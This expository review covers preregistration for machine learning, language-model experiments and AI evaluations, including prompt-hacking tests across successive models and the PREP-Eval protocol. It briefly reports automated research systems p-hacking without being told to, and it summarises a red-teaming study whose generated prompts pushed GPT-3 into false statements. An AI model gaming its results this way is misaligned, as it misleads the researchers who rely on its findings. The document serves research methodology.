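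Versions of the same model usually fail on many of the same questions, which makes the bias smaller. If their scores correlate at 0.75, the expected gain halves to 1.2 points, because only the errors they don't share can separate them and these scale the gain by √(1 − 0.75). A larger test set also reduces the bias. With 10,000 questions and independent errors, the expected gain would be about three quarters of a point, which is small but similar to the improvements papers often claim.

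A whole field can reuse a test set even if each team scores only one model on it. When 20 teams use the same public benchmark and readers notice only the winner, the winner's score is biased upward. Some competitions keep the test answers secret, which stops teams from training on them, but a team that can submit repeatedly still learns which of its versions scored best.

Hofman and colleagues explain how reuse biases scores but do not measure how often it happens. They also describe a problem that occurs even if researchers never use the test set early. In earlier work, some of them tried to predict how often people would repost a social media message. Accuracy was close to 100% when they predicted only whether a message would get at least ten reposts, but when they predicted the number of reposts, the model explained about 35% of the variation.

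The high accuracy is misleading because few messages reach ten reposts. If 1% do, a program that always answers "no" is right 99% of the time. A researcher who tries both versions during training, publishes the first and discards the second will have a valid test score, but for a problem chosen because it was easy. Readers can discover this from a record of the original question, but not from the test set.

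### A plan in two parts

Hofman and colleagues designed a preregistration form for predictive models. Researchers complete the first part before training any model and the second after choosing a final model but before opening the test set. Hofman and colleagues illustrate the form with a model that predicts which Titanic passengers survived.

| Decision | When researchers record it | Example |
|---|---|---|
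| Outcome to predict | Before training | Survived or died |
| Test data | Before training | A random 20% of the passengers |
| Missing values | Before training | Remove every passenger with a missing value |
| Metric | Before training | Precision among the 100 passengers most likely to survive, according to the model |
| Baseline | Before training | Logistic regression on the same information |
| Final model | Before testing | A random forest of 100 decision trees, with its random seed |
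| Earlier use of the test data | Before testing | None |
| Changes to the first part | Before testing | Removed sex and age from the model |

Before filling in the first part, researchers may look for missing values or check how each variable is distributed, but they may not yet look at how the variables relate to the outcome. Between the two parts they can try as many models as they like, because the test set still gives a fair score for whichever one they choose. This makes the form much more suitable for machine learning than a plan that fixes every step of the analysis.

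To see how people would use the form, Hofman and colleagues observed six doctoral students in 90-minute sessions. The students had to predict depression in American teenagers using a 2016 survey with 12 possible outcomes and 24 possible predictors. Beforehand, they received a version of the data with the outcomes shuffled, so they could study the variables without learning which ones predicted depression.

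Several students found it hard to commit. One wanted to register two versions of the problem, one with categories and one with a numerical scale. Others listed options for handling missing values instead of choosing a method. The researchers had to remind several students to decide. They think that without the form, some would have tried both versions and kept the better one. One student registered a method for filling in missing values and later preferred another, but kept the original because of the plan. The form would have allowed the student to switch and report the change.

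In interviews afterwards, Hofman and colleagues asked the six students what they would do if the test score was lower than expected. Three said they would stick to the plan. The other three described changes that involved reusing the test data, which would bias the score unless they reported it. Five of the six still saw benefits in preregistration, most often that it would discourage the machine learning equivalent of p-hacking.

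The study can't show that the form reduces bias, because it included only six students from one university and had no comparison group. The researchers also sat in on the sessions and prompted the students, which wouldn't happen in ordinary use. The study shows that people can misunderstand the form's purpose even after filling it in. Two students wanted to keep updating the plan as they worked. Another noted that someone determined to cheat could ignore the plan without anyone noticing. One student proposed automatic, time-stamped logs of data preparation and training, which would make such cheating harder.

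### The debate in language research

Preregistration was rare in natural language processing (NLP) when van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer argued for it in *Preregistering NLP research* (2021). They found four papers in the field's main archive that mentioned preregistration, two of which shared a plan of their own. They also drafted questions for researchers to answer before starting different kinds of study. Before an error analysis, for example, researchers would write down what mistakes they expect, how they will sample a system's outputs and how many people will judge those outputs.

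Søgaard and colleagues answered two years later with a dialogue between two invented philosophers: Zeny, who supports preregistration, and Socart, who doubts it. They assume that reviewers would assess each plan, as in a registered report.

Delay is one of Socart's main concerns. Socart argues that NLP researchers get results and feedback quickly, which lets others replicate the work soon afterwards, and that reviewing plans would take up more of their time. Zeny replies that reading a plan takes less time than writing a paper, and that larger models have made badly designed experiments expensive. This exchange matters even more for research on today's language models. Van Miltenburg and colleagues see slower research as a benefit, because once a journal has accepted a plan, researchers can take their time without worrying that a competitor will publish first.

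Socart thinks this would only move the race to an earlier stage. A researcher could register a good idea, discourage everyone else from pursuing it and never run the experiment. Keeping plans private until publication would avoid this, but then two groups could unknowingly do the same study. Van Miltenburg and colleagues would not mind, because two independent studies with the same result are better evidence than one.

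They also expect preregistration to add little work, since researchers already have to provide much of the same information to ethics boards or when they release data and models. Socart expects the forms to grow as administrators add requirements. Both could be right at different times. A form with nine questions takes little time to fill in, but authors would spend much longer on their answers if a journal rejected papers over small departures from the completed form.

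The disagreement about exploration is more fundamental. Socart's example is a study of multilingual BERT, a language model trained on many languages. The study found that the model could transfer what it had learned between languages, even those with different scripts, and did so best when their structures were similar. Researchers could hardly have listed these findings in advance. Zeny answers that exploratory work need not be registered. But if reviewers trust registered studies more, Socart says, supervisors will steer their students away from exploration. Zeny would welcome that, while Søgaard and colleagues consider it a drawback.

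Socart also describes how a researcher can cheat by looking at the data, noticing which hypothesis fits and registering only that one. Registering before data collection would prevent this, but few NLP papers introduce new data. As partial remedies, van Miltenburg and colleagues suggest following up a positive result with a registered test on newly collected data, or registering the human evaluation of a model's outputs, which nobody can see before the model produces them.

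Søgaard and colleagues also doubt that preregistration would do much for negative results. A researcher needs only one setting in which a technique works to show that it can help, but would have to rule out every setting to show that it never helps. The failed network of Palm and colleagues illustrates the difficulty. But this asymmetry comes from vague hypotheses. If a plan predicts that a technique will raise a particular model's accuracy by at least two points on three named datasets, one experiment can contradict it as easily as confirm it. Either result would apply only to that model and those datasets.

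Some of the dialogue's warnings are plausible, but it offers no evidence from NLP for them. One is that preregistration could increase p-hacking because researchers feel bound to defend a public prediction. As a compromise, Søgaard and colleagues would require reviewed plans only for confirmatory research where a false positive could do serious harm, such as work on legal or medical decision systems. Authors who had not registered could still publish if they labelled their work exploratory. This would spare most researchers from having to register, but ethics reviewers would have to judge a study's risk before they knew its results.

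### What the share of negative results can prove

The best-known evidence for registered reports is their high share of negative results. Forde and Paganini cite figures of 61% for registered reports and 3% for psychology journals. Supporters can attribute the gap to reviewing papers before the results exist.

But a gap would also arise if researchers sent their riskier hypotheses to registered reports. Suppose 40% of the hypotheses in registered reports are true, each study has 90% power, and each false hypothesis has a 5% chance of a positive result. The share of positive results will be

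0.40 × 0.90 + 0.60 × 0.05 = 0.39,

which leaves exactly 61% negative. If 80% of the hypotheses in ordinary papers were true, an equally honest literature would have 73% positive results. Much of the gap could therefore come from the hypotheses rather than the review process.

But the choice of hypotheses cannot easily explain all of the difference. Even if every hypothesis in the ordinary journals were true, studies with 90% power would give 90% positive results, not 97%. Most psychology studies have less power than that, so the ordinary literature almost certainly leaves out negative results or turns some of them into positive ones. The comparison is good evidence of a problem in ordinary publishing, but it does not show how much of that problem registered reports would remove.

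A journal could measure the effect of reviewing projects before their results by randomly assigning similar projects to review before or after. None of the three workshops did this, and there is little other evidence. Søgaard and colleagues cite research in experimental economics that found greater reliance on preregistration improves estimates of effect sizes. They know of only one study on whether preregistration makes people trust research more, and it was too small to be conclusive.

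### Proposals for an AI safety registry

AI safety researchers have the same problem with unpublished failures. A forum post, *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments*, proposes a journal that accepts negative and neutral results, linked to a registry of plans. Researchers would submit a protocol and ideally be guaranteed publication whatever they found. Others could then avoid repeating failed experiments, and automated researchers might one day use thousands of such results to forecast how AI systems will behave.

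The post lists serious drawbacks. A failed experiment is almost worthless as evidence if the team was incompetent, so the journal would need capable reviewers, who might have better uses for their time. AI companies would keep some of their work out of the registry. Some safety experiments could produce dangerous information, which would put a researcher who had promised to publish in a difficult position. Even withdrawing a registered study could be revealing, because outsiders would know what the researcher had tested and could guess why the results never appeared.

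The author concludes that a full registry is probably not a good idea, because it would cost a lot and would probably not attract enough researchers. Small grants for writing up negative results, or public support from well-known researchers, might bring some of the benefit for less money. The 2021 NeurIPS workshop produced few papers, which supports the doubt that enough researchers would take part. However, safety researchers may have more use for negative results than the average machine learning researcher, because part of what they want to know is which safeguards fail.

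It is unclear whether anyone has since built the combined registry and journal. Safety researchers who only want to time-stamp a plan can already use general registries such as the Open Science Framework and AsPredicted, which also let authors keep a plan private until they are ready to release it. But a researcher with a negative result would still have to find a journal willing to publish it.

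## Preregistering experiments on language models

A time-stamped plan is useful only if it records the choices that could change the result. Experiments on language models involve many such choices, and some, such as the wording of a prompt, look trivial. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) ran 2,430 versions of one simple psychology experiment to show how much such choices can change a finding.

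### One experiment in 2,430 versions

The experiment tests for anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to move towards a number they have just seen (the anchor). Suppose researchers ask one group whether a river is longer than 1,000 kilometres and another group whether it is longer than 3,000. Both groups then estimate its length. If the typical estimates are 1,600 and 2,400 kilometres, the anchoring index is the 800-kilometre difference between them divided by the 2,000-kilometre difference between the anchors, or 0.4. An index of 0 means that the anchor had no effect, and a negative index means that the estimates moved away from it. People usually score between 0.3 and 0.6.

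Vaccaro gave such questions to language models and varied six things.

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Model | Nine, from the Gemini, OpenAI and Llama families |
| System prompt (standing instructions to the model) | A human-like persona, an incentive, or none |
| Distance of the anchor | High, medium or low |
| How the anchor appears | In a comparison, embedded in the text, or incidentally |
| Question | Five estimation questions |
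| Outliers | Keep or exclude |

The options multiply to 9 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 5 × 2 = 2,430 specifications, and a researcher could defend any of them in a paper. The index ranged from strongly negative to above 1.

Vaccaro displayed the results as a specification curve, which plots each specification as a point, usually ordered from lowest result to highest. If nearly all the points lie on the same side of zero, the direction of the effect hardly depends on the researcher's choices. Vaccaro's curve runs from well below zero to well above the human range, so a researcher who reported only part of it could conclude that language models anchor as people do, that they don't anchor at all, or that they do the reverse.

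A researcher who reports several models can still choose them for their results. There are 84 ways to pick three models out of nine, so the researcher could look for three that all show anchoring and present their agreement as a robustness check.

A specification curve is not a confidence interval, and the share of points above zero is not the probability that the effect exists, because adding more versions of one kind would change that share. Some of the spread in Vaccaro's curve may also reflect real differences, such as one model anchoring when another doesn't. But if a result depends on how the researcher treats outliers, that is a reason to doubt it. Vaccaro calls the simulation illustrative and takes no position on whether language models anchor.

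### What the template asks for

Vaccaro proposes a preregistration template for behavioural experiments on language models, because these experiments are cheap to rerun and leave many choices open to researchers. Vaccaro lists 31 such choices. Studies of people also leave many choices open, but recruiting participants costs enough to discourage researchers from trying them all. Benchmarks are cheap to rerun, but their questions and scoring are fixed.

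| Field | What the researcher records | What could otherwise change after the results |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Exact version, such as "gpt-4-0125-preview", and the date of access; for a downloadable model, the exact file | Switching to a version that gives a better result |
| Prompts | Every word, including system messages and worked examples | Rewording until the effect appears |
| Decoding settings | Temperature (how random the replies are), random seeds, limits on length and retries | Rerunning until the replies fit |
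| Exclusions | Whether to drop, retry or count refusals and unreadable replies | Dropping inconvenient replies |
| Grader | If a model scores the replies, its version, its prompt and a rule for disagreements | Changing to a more generous grader |
| Pilot history | How many prompts and which models the researcher tried, and whether the results shaped the hypothesis | Presenting the winner of a search as the first attempt |

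The researcher also names the primary outcome, the statistical test and the decision rule, and confirms that data collection hasn't begun. If the study will compare several prompts or models, the plan lists all of them and the paper reports all of them. Plans can have stages. For instance, a researcher may write that if accuracy in the pilot falls below 20%, they will add 500 tokens of context to the prompt. Under the template, the researcher can't invent that rule after seeing the pilot.

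Pilot history, the record of what a researcher tried before registering, is the least familiar of these fields. A researcher can reasonably try fifteen prompts before registering one, since prompts usually need some development. But readers should trust the registered prompt less if the researcher chose it because it gave the expected answer, and without this field they would not know about the other fourteen.

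A single registered version still covers only one of the possible specifications. Vaccaro says researchers can instead register the whole set of versions, with a rule for combining their results, such as taking the average or the worst case. For the anchoring question, that would be far more informative than a result from any one specification.

### When a run costs a dollar

Horton (2023), in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, argued that preregistration would not work for experiments that use language models in place of people. Horton ran classic economics experiments on GPT-3 for a total of about $50. In Horton's view, registries work because traditional experiments have a high fixed cost, and the benefit of registering is hard to see when a run costs "$1 and 30 seconds". Horton preferred a norm of "push button" reproducibility, where anyone can copy the code, rerun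 the experiment and check whether slightly different wording changes the result.

Vaccaro draws the opposite conclusion from the same low cost. At the usual 5% error rate, finding a false positive takes twenty independent tries on average, or $20 and ten minutes by Horton's figures. Running all 2,430 specifications would take only about 20 hours and cost $2,430. Vaccaro compares this with meta-analysis, which pools published studies and can be redone endlessly at almost no cost. Registries for such reviews now have wide support because their authors have so many choices.

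An advantage of Horton's proposal is that a sceptical reader can test a suspicious finding for a few dollars, which is impossible with a study of 500 people. But rerunning the published code only confirms that it produces the published result. Vaccaro points out that a rerun does not reveal the abandoned versions, and that reviewers with deadlines seldom look for them. Horton's argument is most convincing for the use he mainly had in mind, trying out ideas on a model before testing them on people. If the evidence in the final paper comes from people, the human study is the one that needs a plan.

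In the February 2026 version of their paper, Horton, Filippas and Manning compare "prompt hacking" to p-hacking and propose to counter it by making code public and showing results under many variations of the prompt. In one of their experiments, simulated people judge whether a shop acts fairly when it raises the price of snow shovels after a storm. They repeated it in ten languages, with ten alternative scenarios, and with ten more that GPT-4 had written specifically to produce different answers.

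Letting GPT-4 write the variations is a sensible precaution because it takes part of the choice away from the researcher. But researchers can still run thirty variations and publish only the ten that agree, unless their plan lists all thirty. The authors disclose a financial interest in Expected Parrot, the company whose website hosts the documentation for the software they recommend for such reruns. This interest doesn't affect the logic of either remedy.

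### Registering after the search

Vaccaro also answers an objection much like Socart's, that a researcher can try many options first and then register the one that worked best. The pilot-history field is meant to discourage this. Vaccaro concedes that a dishonest researcher can lie in it, but argues that a written record makes lying riskier, especially if the researcher also has to share the raw outputs.

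In a study of people, collecting new data mostly prevents researchers from passing off a chance result as a successful prediction. If a psychologist finds a chance result in 100 students, registers it as a prediction and then recruits 100 new students, the result will usually not reappear, because the new sample doesn't share the random quirks of the old one.

A researcher studying a language model can often see the data before registering the experiment. At temperature 0, a model always picks its most likely next token, so the same prompt and questions give almost the same answers after registration as before. Raising the temperature makes replies vary more, but any bias that the prompt causes in that model will remain. A researcher who registers an experiment after seeing it work can therefore run a "confirmatory" test whose result is already known.

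### Running the plan on a model that does not exist yet

Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose making the data unavailable again by preregistering for a model that has not been released, so that nobody can tune a prompt to that model. The researcher develops the prompt and analysis on current models, then registers them with a description of which future models will qualify. The researcher then runs the confirmatory analysis on the first qualifying model released.

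The plan has to describe eligible models precisely enough that an outsider could decide whether any new release qualifies. Thomas and colleagues recommend naming the eligible model families and setting criteria such as a price limit, a minimum benchmark score and a limit on the share of unreadable answers. The plan should also specify what happens if a company launches a new family. Without such rules, a researcher who dislikes the result on the first model could find a reason to wait for the second.

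The method is meant mainly for studies that use a language model as a measuring instrument, for instance to sort thousands of documents. Thomas and colleagues tested it on two such tasks whose correct answers they knew.

In the first example, a model reads 100 peer reviews and labels each as written by a human or by AI. The reviews date from 2020, before the public had access to capable chatbots, so the assumed true share of AI-written reviews is 0%. The imagined researcher wants a headline about AI flooding peer review.

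The second task uses food diaries. A model reads what a person ate on two consecutive days and decides which day had fewer calories. The imagined researcher claims that an intervention between the two days made people eat less, and so wants the model to answer "Day 2" as often as possible. In reality there was no intervention. The second day had fewer calories in about half of all 9,161 pairs of days, and in 49 of the 100 pairs that Thomas and colleagues used.

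They ran both tasks on 20 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, in 11 configurations. A configuration produces a hack if at least 3% of the valid answers are "AI" in the review task, or at least 53% are "Day 2" in the diet task. The last two columns show the number of models on which each configuration produced a hack.

| Configuration | What it changes | Hacks, reviews | Hacks, diet |
|---|---|---|---|
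| Zero-shot | Plain question, temperature 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Counterfactual | Asks the model to consider evidence for the wanted answer | 3 | 1 |
| Instructional | Gives a role and detailed criteria | 0 | 5 |
| Directional | Hints at the wanted answer | 2 | 4 |
| Few-shot | Adds solved examples | 0 | 8 |
| Framed, with rules | Calls the method or intervention promising and adds rules for unclear cases | 5 | 3 |
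| Low top-p | Plain question; restricts the model to its likeliest words | 0 | 7 |
| High temperature | Plain question, temperature 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Batched | Ten items in one prompt | 4 | 2 |
| Batched, low top-p | As above, with likeliest words only | 3 | 2 |
| Batched, high temperature | As above, at temperature 2 | 4 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **23** | **44** |

If more than half of a model's answers were unreadable, Thomas and colleagues discarded its result for that configuration.

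To score the protocol, let *H*(*m*, *c*) be 1 if configuration *c* produces a hack on model *m* and 0 if it does not, and let next(*m*, *c*) be the next released model that gives valid answers in that configuration. The mitigation rate is

(number of pairs with *H*(*m*, *c*) = 1 and *H*(next(*m*, *c*), *c*) = 0) / (number of pairs with *H*(*m*, *c*) = 1 that have a next model).

For example, the counterfactual prompt led Grok 4 Fast to label 5% of the reviews as AI-written. The next model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, labelled none, so the protocol would have stopped this hack. With the same prompt, GPT 5.1 labelled 3% as AI-written and the next valid model, Grok 4.1 Fast, labelled 6%, so that hack would have survived.

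### What carried over to the next model

In the review task, 17 of the 23 hacks disappeared on the next model, a mitigation rate of 73.9% (95% interval: 53.5% to 87.5%). In the diet task, 32 of 44 disappeared, a rate of 72.7% (95% interval: 58.2% to 83.7%).

Most of those comparisons cover models that already existed, but Thomas and colleagues also followed their own protocol. On 25 March 2026 they registered the datasets, configurations, thresholds and exclusion rules, and six days later xAI's Grok 4.20 became the first eligible model. The most recent model before it, GPT 5.4, had produced seven hacks, one on the reviews and six on the diaries. Six of the seven did not carry over to Grok 4.20. The next five eligible models, up to Claude Opus 4.8 in late May, were exploratory follow-ups.

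Six out of seven is 86%, but the exact 95% confidence interval runs from 42% to nearly 100%. Even that is too narrow, because it treats the seven as independent, and six of them come from one model's answers about the same 100 pairs of days. GPT 5.4 was also missing from the pilot models listed in the preregistration, because it had come out shortly before. Starting the comparison from the previous model, GPT 5.3, makes little difference to the result, since none of its five hacks carried over to Grok 4.20.

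The prospective test confirms that a hack can easily fail on a new model. It is too small to show how often.

### How many of the hacks were noise

A threshold of 53 out of 100 is low, because someone who flipped a fair coin for every pair of days would get at least 53 heads about 31% of the time. The models reached it less often, in 44 of the 184 valid results (24%), because they could read the diaries. If a model has a 20% chance of misjudging each pair and no preference for either day, its count of "Day 2" answers would average 49.4 with a standard deviation of 4, and would reach 53 about 22% of the time. Ordinary mistakes could therefore explain most of the diet hacks.

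The counterfactual, directional and framed prompts were meant to push the models towards the wanted answer, so they should have produced more hacks than the plain question. In the diet task, however, 8 of 52 valid results from these prompts (15%) crossed the threshold, compared with 12 of 36 (33%) from the plain question, with or without low top-p.

Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that a one-sided test at the 5% level would require 59% on 100 pairs, but say they set a lower threshold to make a shift of about three points detectable. Only two results reached 59%, both on Gemini 3.1 Pro, and neither stayed that high on the next model. One of them, 59.09%, would still not have been significant, because that percentage can come from at most 88 valid answers.

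The mitigation rate also needs a baseline. If most configurations produce no hack on most models, a hack will usually disappear on the next model even if the protocol has no effect. The published results allow a comparison with this baseline.

| | Reviews | Diet |
|---|---|---|
| Hacks that disappeared on the next model | 17 of 23 (74%) | 32 of 44 (73%) |
| All valid results that were not hacks | 174 of 197 (88%) | 140 of 184 (76%) |
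| Hack on the next model, after a hack | 6 of 23 (26%) | 12 of 44 (27%) |
| Hack on the next model, after no hack | 16 of 163 (10%) | 31 of 129 (24%) |

In the diet task, a configuration that had just produced a hack was barely more likely to produce another than one that had not. Finding the best prompt for the current model would have given a researcher almost no advantage on the next model. The prospective test fits this pattern. One of the six diet configurations that produced a hack on GPT 5.4 also produced one on Grok 4.20, compared with two of the five that had not.

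In the review task, by contrast, a hack made another one more than twice as likely, which suggests that some configurations have a real and lasting effect. The hacks came from prompts that pushed towards the answer "AI", from high temperature, and from showing ten reviews at once. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, labelled 11% to 13% of the human reviews as AI-written when it read them in batches and none when it read them one at a time. No hack came from the plain question at temperature 0.

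P-hacking mostly exploits noise, so the finding that many diet hacks were noise does not count against the protocol. Trying the 11 configurations produced at least one diet hack on 15 of the 18 models that gave valid answers. A researcher who had to name one configuration beforehand and run it on the next model would have succeeded about a quarter of the time. With a proper 5% test, a result due entirely to luck would survive about one time in twenty, so the low threshold makes the protocol look worse than it would in a normal study. The 73% is a poor estimate of how much protection other researchers would get, because it depends mostly on how easy these two tasks were to hack.

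It is also unclear how much of the protection comes from the new model and how much from running the test again. The published results happen to allow a check, because restricting a model to likely words should change nothing at temperature 0, so the zero-shot and low top-p configurations are in theory the same experiment run twice. Together they produced 12 diet hacks. In 4 of the 12, the other configuration stayed below the threshold on the same model, and in 7 of the 12, the same configuration stayed below it on the next model. A new model seems to stop more hacks than a repeat on the old one, but the numbers are very small, and some services may not apply the temperature setting exactly as sent.

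### Attempts to beat the protocol

Thomas and colleagues tested several ways a determined researcher might get around the rule, including registering the configuration that scored highest on the latest model and registering the one that had worked most often so far. With either strategy, the mitigation rate was at least 60% in both tasks. They also varied the thresholds and found high mitigation rates except when the thresholds were very low. If the threshold for the review task rises from 3% to 5%, nine hacks remain, and according to the published results, none of them carried over.

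A researcher could also restrict the plan to one company's models, which may resemble one another. Thomas and colleagues report that the mitigation rate stayed at 50% or higher for every provider, though some of these figures rest on few cases. The weakness is clearer for the framed prompt, which produced five review hacks, all on OpenAI models. Four of the five carried over to the next eligible model when only OpenAI models were eligible, but only one did, from GPT 5.3 to GPT 5.4, when all four companies' models were. The list of eligible models is therefore the most important line in the plan, and a reviewer should be suspicious of a short one. A researcher could gain a similar advantage by predicting which company will release next, though Thomas and colleagues doubt that releases are so predictable.

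Researchers could defeat the protocol by registering many configurations separately and reporting only the one that succeeds. Preregistration in general has this weakness. Thomas and colleagues note that AsPredicted flags near-duplicate plans and that the Open Science Framework makes plans public after an embargo, which makes this harder to hide.

Waiting for a better model may not give researchers the same protection as preregistering. The review task gives some support for waiting, because none of the last five models in the study produced a hack there, but several of the later models still did in the diet task. Across both tasks, four of the six models released after the preregistration allowed at least one hack. Researchers who are free to search the new model need only one configuration that produces a hack.

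Thomas and colleagues checked whether the safeguard also hid real effects. They resampled the food diaries so that the second day really was lower in 55% to 95% of the pairs. They then compared how often an effect that one model detected appeared on the next model with how often it appeared when they measured the same model again. The confidence intervals overlapped at every effect size. This is reassuring, but overlapping intervals can't rule out a modest loss of power, and the check covers only the diet task.

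The protocol also delays experiments. A researcher who registered on a random day between August 2025 and May 2026 would have waited an average of 14.5 days for the next eligible model, with a median wait of 10.3 days. Recruiting a new human sample usually takes far longer. Researchers might have to wait much longer for a new model if their plan is restricted to one provider or to downloadable models.

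Thomas and colleagues also want to build the rule into automated research systems. Other studies have found such systems p-hacking without being told to, and they can try configurations much faster than a person can. It would be easy to make a system file its plan automatically, but someone would have to prevent it from filing hundreds of plans.

### Questions about one particular model

Waiting for the next model makes sense when researchers use the model only to analyze texts, such as reviews or diaries. The texts don't change with the model, so a true claim about them should hold when a different competent model analyzes them. If the effect disappears, it most likely came from the old model or its prompt.

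Vaccaro's anchoring experiment studies the models themselves. Suppose a researcher finds that one model anchors strongly, then preregisters the experiment and finds no effect in the next model. The first finding could have been a product of the researcher's search, or the two models could differ. The new result cannot show which explanation is right, because it comes from a different model. Many questions in AI safety are also about a particular model. A company deciding whether to release a model needs to know what that model does, and a preregistered result on its successor would come too late and concern the wrong system.

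For such questions, researchers can hold back the test items instead of the model. They can develop their prompts on one set of questions, register the plan, and only then draw or write the questions for the confirmatory test. In the diet task, the 100 pairs came from 9,161, so researchers could draw a new random sample immediately. A hack that depended on chance errors about the first 100 pairs would usually fail on the next 100, even on the same model. The new questions serve as a held-out test set for the prompt rather than for a trained model, and this works only if the researcher uses the set only once.

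If the framed prompt makes OpenAI's models mistake polished human writing for AI writing, testing them on new reviews will not remove that bias. A researcher who wants to make a general claim about a model therefore has to vary the prompt too, by registering a set of wordings and reporting the results for all of them, as Vaccaro recommends. If the question is about a single product with a fixed system prompt, such as a company's customer-service chatbot, the prompt is part of what the researcher is studying, and varying it would answer a different question.

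A finding that replicates on the next model can still be false. Successive models often learn from similar text, so they may share a bias that reproduces the false finding, even if the researcher registered the study honestly. When a study uses a model as an instrument, researchers can check its labels directly by having people label a random sample of the items and comparing the results. Thomas and colleagues point out that using such a sample to correct the model's labels statistically does not stop p-hacking, since the researcher can still tune the prompt until the corrected estimate is significant. A plan can combine the two checks by fixing the human sample and the correction method in advance and doing the final run on a model that nobody has used yet.

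## PREP-Eval and official guidance on planning AI evaluations

Vaccaro's template is for researchers who run behavioural experiments on language models. Companies and public bodies usually test an AI system to inform a decision, such as whether to release it, buy it or use it to replace an older one. *PREP-Eval* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues, 2026) proposes a protocol for planning evaluations of any kind of AI, aimed particularly at small and medium-sized teams. Two of the paper's ten authors work at the European Commission's AI Office but wrote in a personal capacity.

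Carro and colleagues complain that the largest AI developers say little about why they chose the benchmarks in their model reports, or whether they ran others and left out the scores. Readers could check this if the developer had deposited a plan beforehand.

### Six phases

Carro and colleagues modelled the protocol on CRISP-DM, a step-by-step guide to data-mining projects from the late 1990s.

| Phase | What the team does |
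|---|---|
| 1. Goals and objectives | States the purpose, the technical objectives, the resources and the risks |
| 2. Evaluation design | Compares possible methods, justifies its choice and specifies the analysis |
| 3. Project plan | Writes a timetable, collects comments and preregisters everything so far |
| 4. Data collection | Runs pilots, then the full experiment, and cleans the data |
| 5. Data analysis | Explores the data, runs the planned analysis and checks its assumptions |
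| 6. Conclusions and review | Draws conclusions and files a final report that explains every deviation from the plan |

The team may change its plan after phase 3, provided it documents and explains each change. Carro and colleagues are quite permissive here, letting the team wait until phase 5, after a first look at the data, to set its rules for excluding data. In the invented chatbot study, dropping 100 disputed requests removed almost all of the effect, so a team that wants a confirmatory result should settle its exclusions in phase 2.

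Phase 1 separates the project's purpose from its technical objectives. The purpose is the question somebody needs answered. The technical objectives specify what the team will measure to answer it, and how precisely. According to Carro and colleagues, many teams start by deciding what to measure and never clearly state why, which can bias everything that follows.

One example shows why it helps to write down both an evaluation's purpose and its technical objectives. The purpose is to find out whether CHOPS, an AI agent, could support or replace human customer service staff. The technical objectives are to measure the agent's accuracy on two kinds of request and the amount of text it reads and writes per question. The evaluators compare CHOPS only with other AI systems, not with humans answering the same questions, so they could meet every technical objective and still not know whether the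 agent is as good as a human.

In phase 2, the team surveys available methods and picks one for reasons beyond its popularity. It also names its estimator, Carro and colleagues' term for the main result of an evaluation. An estimator can be as simple as an average score or as complex as a statistical model that predicts success on new tasks. In red teaming, where testers try to make a system misbehave, Carro and colleagues want the team to estimate risk from the likelihood and impact of the faults it finds, instead of collecting as many faults as possible.

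The task lists don't include a threat model. They cover the setting where people will use the system and the risks of that setting, but a team studying misuse would have to add the attacker's goal, knowledge, resources and access. These belong in phase 1 because the choice of method in phase 2 depends on them.

In phase 3, outside comments can improve the plan and make cheating harder. If reviewers may demand even small changes, a team that has secretly finished its study can't easily pass it off as a plan.

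### A plan for comparing two face recognition systems

In the clearest of the six examples, a hypothetical one, police in an unnamed country use system A to search recordings from airports and stations for suspects' faces. The authorities are considering a newer system B and want to know whether it is better. Carro and colleagues fill in phases 1 to 3 as the evaluators might.

| Decision | Entry in the plan |
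|---|---|
| Purpose | Determine whether B is better than A at airports and stations; others decide whether to replace A |
| Metrics | Sensitivity (how often the system finds a person who is there), specificity (how often it correctly reports nobody), accuracy, balanced accuracy and F-score |
| Precision | An error below 1% for every metric, including within subgroups |
| Video | 1,000 hours from a random sample of sites, one snapshot per second |
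| Faces | 1,500, with ten for each combination of three genders, five age groups and ten racial categories |
| Settings | Default settings for both systems, with no tuning |
| Analysis | Every metric, overall and for each combination, with standard errors |
| Resources | Three people, 18 weeks and $100,000 |

Several of these decisions are sound. The evaluators use their own recordings because public benchmarks may have been in the systems' training data and may not resemble a busy station. They can't favour one system by tuning it more carefully than the others. They also publish the plan and collect comments for two weeks from the police, transport authorities, civil rights organisations and technical experts.

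Those commenters would have a good deal to say. The plan cannot reach its own target for precision. If five of the ten people in a group appear in the video, missing one of them lowers the group's sensitivity by 20 percentage points. For a true sensitivity of 90%, a standard error of 1 point requires

0.9 × 0.1/0.01² = 900 people

who appear in the video, in every group. Each person may appear in many snapshots, but a system that has trouble with someone's face will probably miss that person repeatedly, so extra snapshots are a poor substitute for extra people. Even the overall figure would have a standard error of about 1.1 points if half of the 1,500 people appeared.

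The plan also names five metrics and 150 groups, which makes 750 within-group comparisons, but it specifies no primary endpoint, statistical test or correction for multiple comparisons. If the two systems were equally good, tests at the 5% level would still find about 37 significant differences on average, and a supporter of either system could cite the ones that favor it. The technical objectives include performance in different light and with moving people, but the analysis omits both. The plan gives a total of 360,000 snapshots, but 1,000 hours at one snapshot per second would produce 3.6 million.

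The evaluators could fix most of this before spending any money by making sensitivity at an agreed false-alarm rate the primary endpoint and comparing the ten racial categories instead of 150 small groups. Each category would then have 150 faces. With half of them in the video, the standard error would be about 3.5 points, which is low enough to detect a large disparity but not a small one.

All these faults are visible on paper, which is a good argument for writing plans down. But the people who wrote this plan also designed the protocol, and they still missed them. A team can complete every step and end up with a poor design, so the outside review probably matters more than the form.

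### Five reconstructed plans

The other five examples apply the protocol to existing studies, none of which had a public preregistration. Carro and colleagues reconstructed the plans from the published papers and estimated the timetables. The five reconstructions and one hypothetical case illustrate how to use PREP-Eval but don't test whether it improves results.

In a 2023 red-teaming study, researchers built a program that wrote prompts to make GPT-3 produce false statements. Human judges rated 74% of the resulting statements obviously false, compared with 30% for ordinary prompts. The reconstructed plan for the study defines success as exceeding 70%, but because the plan was written afterwards, it can't show whether the researchers had chosen that threshold before they measured 74%. Carro and colleagues note that the study reported no confidence intervals and used only 100 prompts. The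 95% interval for 74 out of 100 runs from about 65% to 83%, so the increase over 30% is clear, but the true rate could be below the 70% threshold.

To test the protocol, someone could randomly assign teams to plan the same evaluation with or without it, then compare how often their conclusions hold up on new data.

### Guidance from NIST and the International Network

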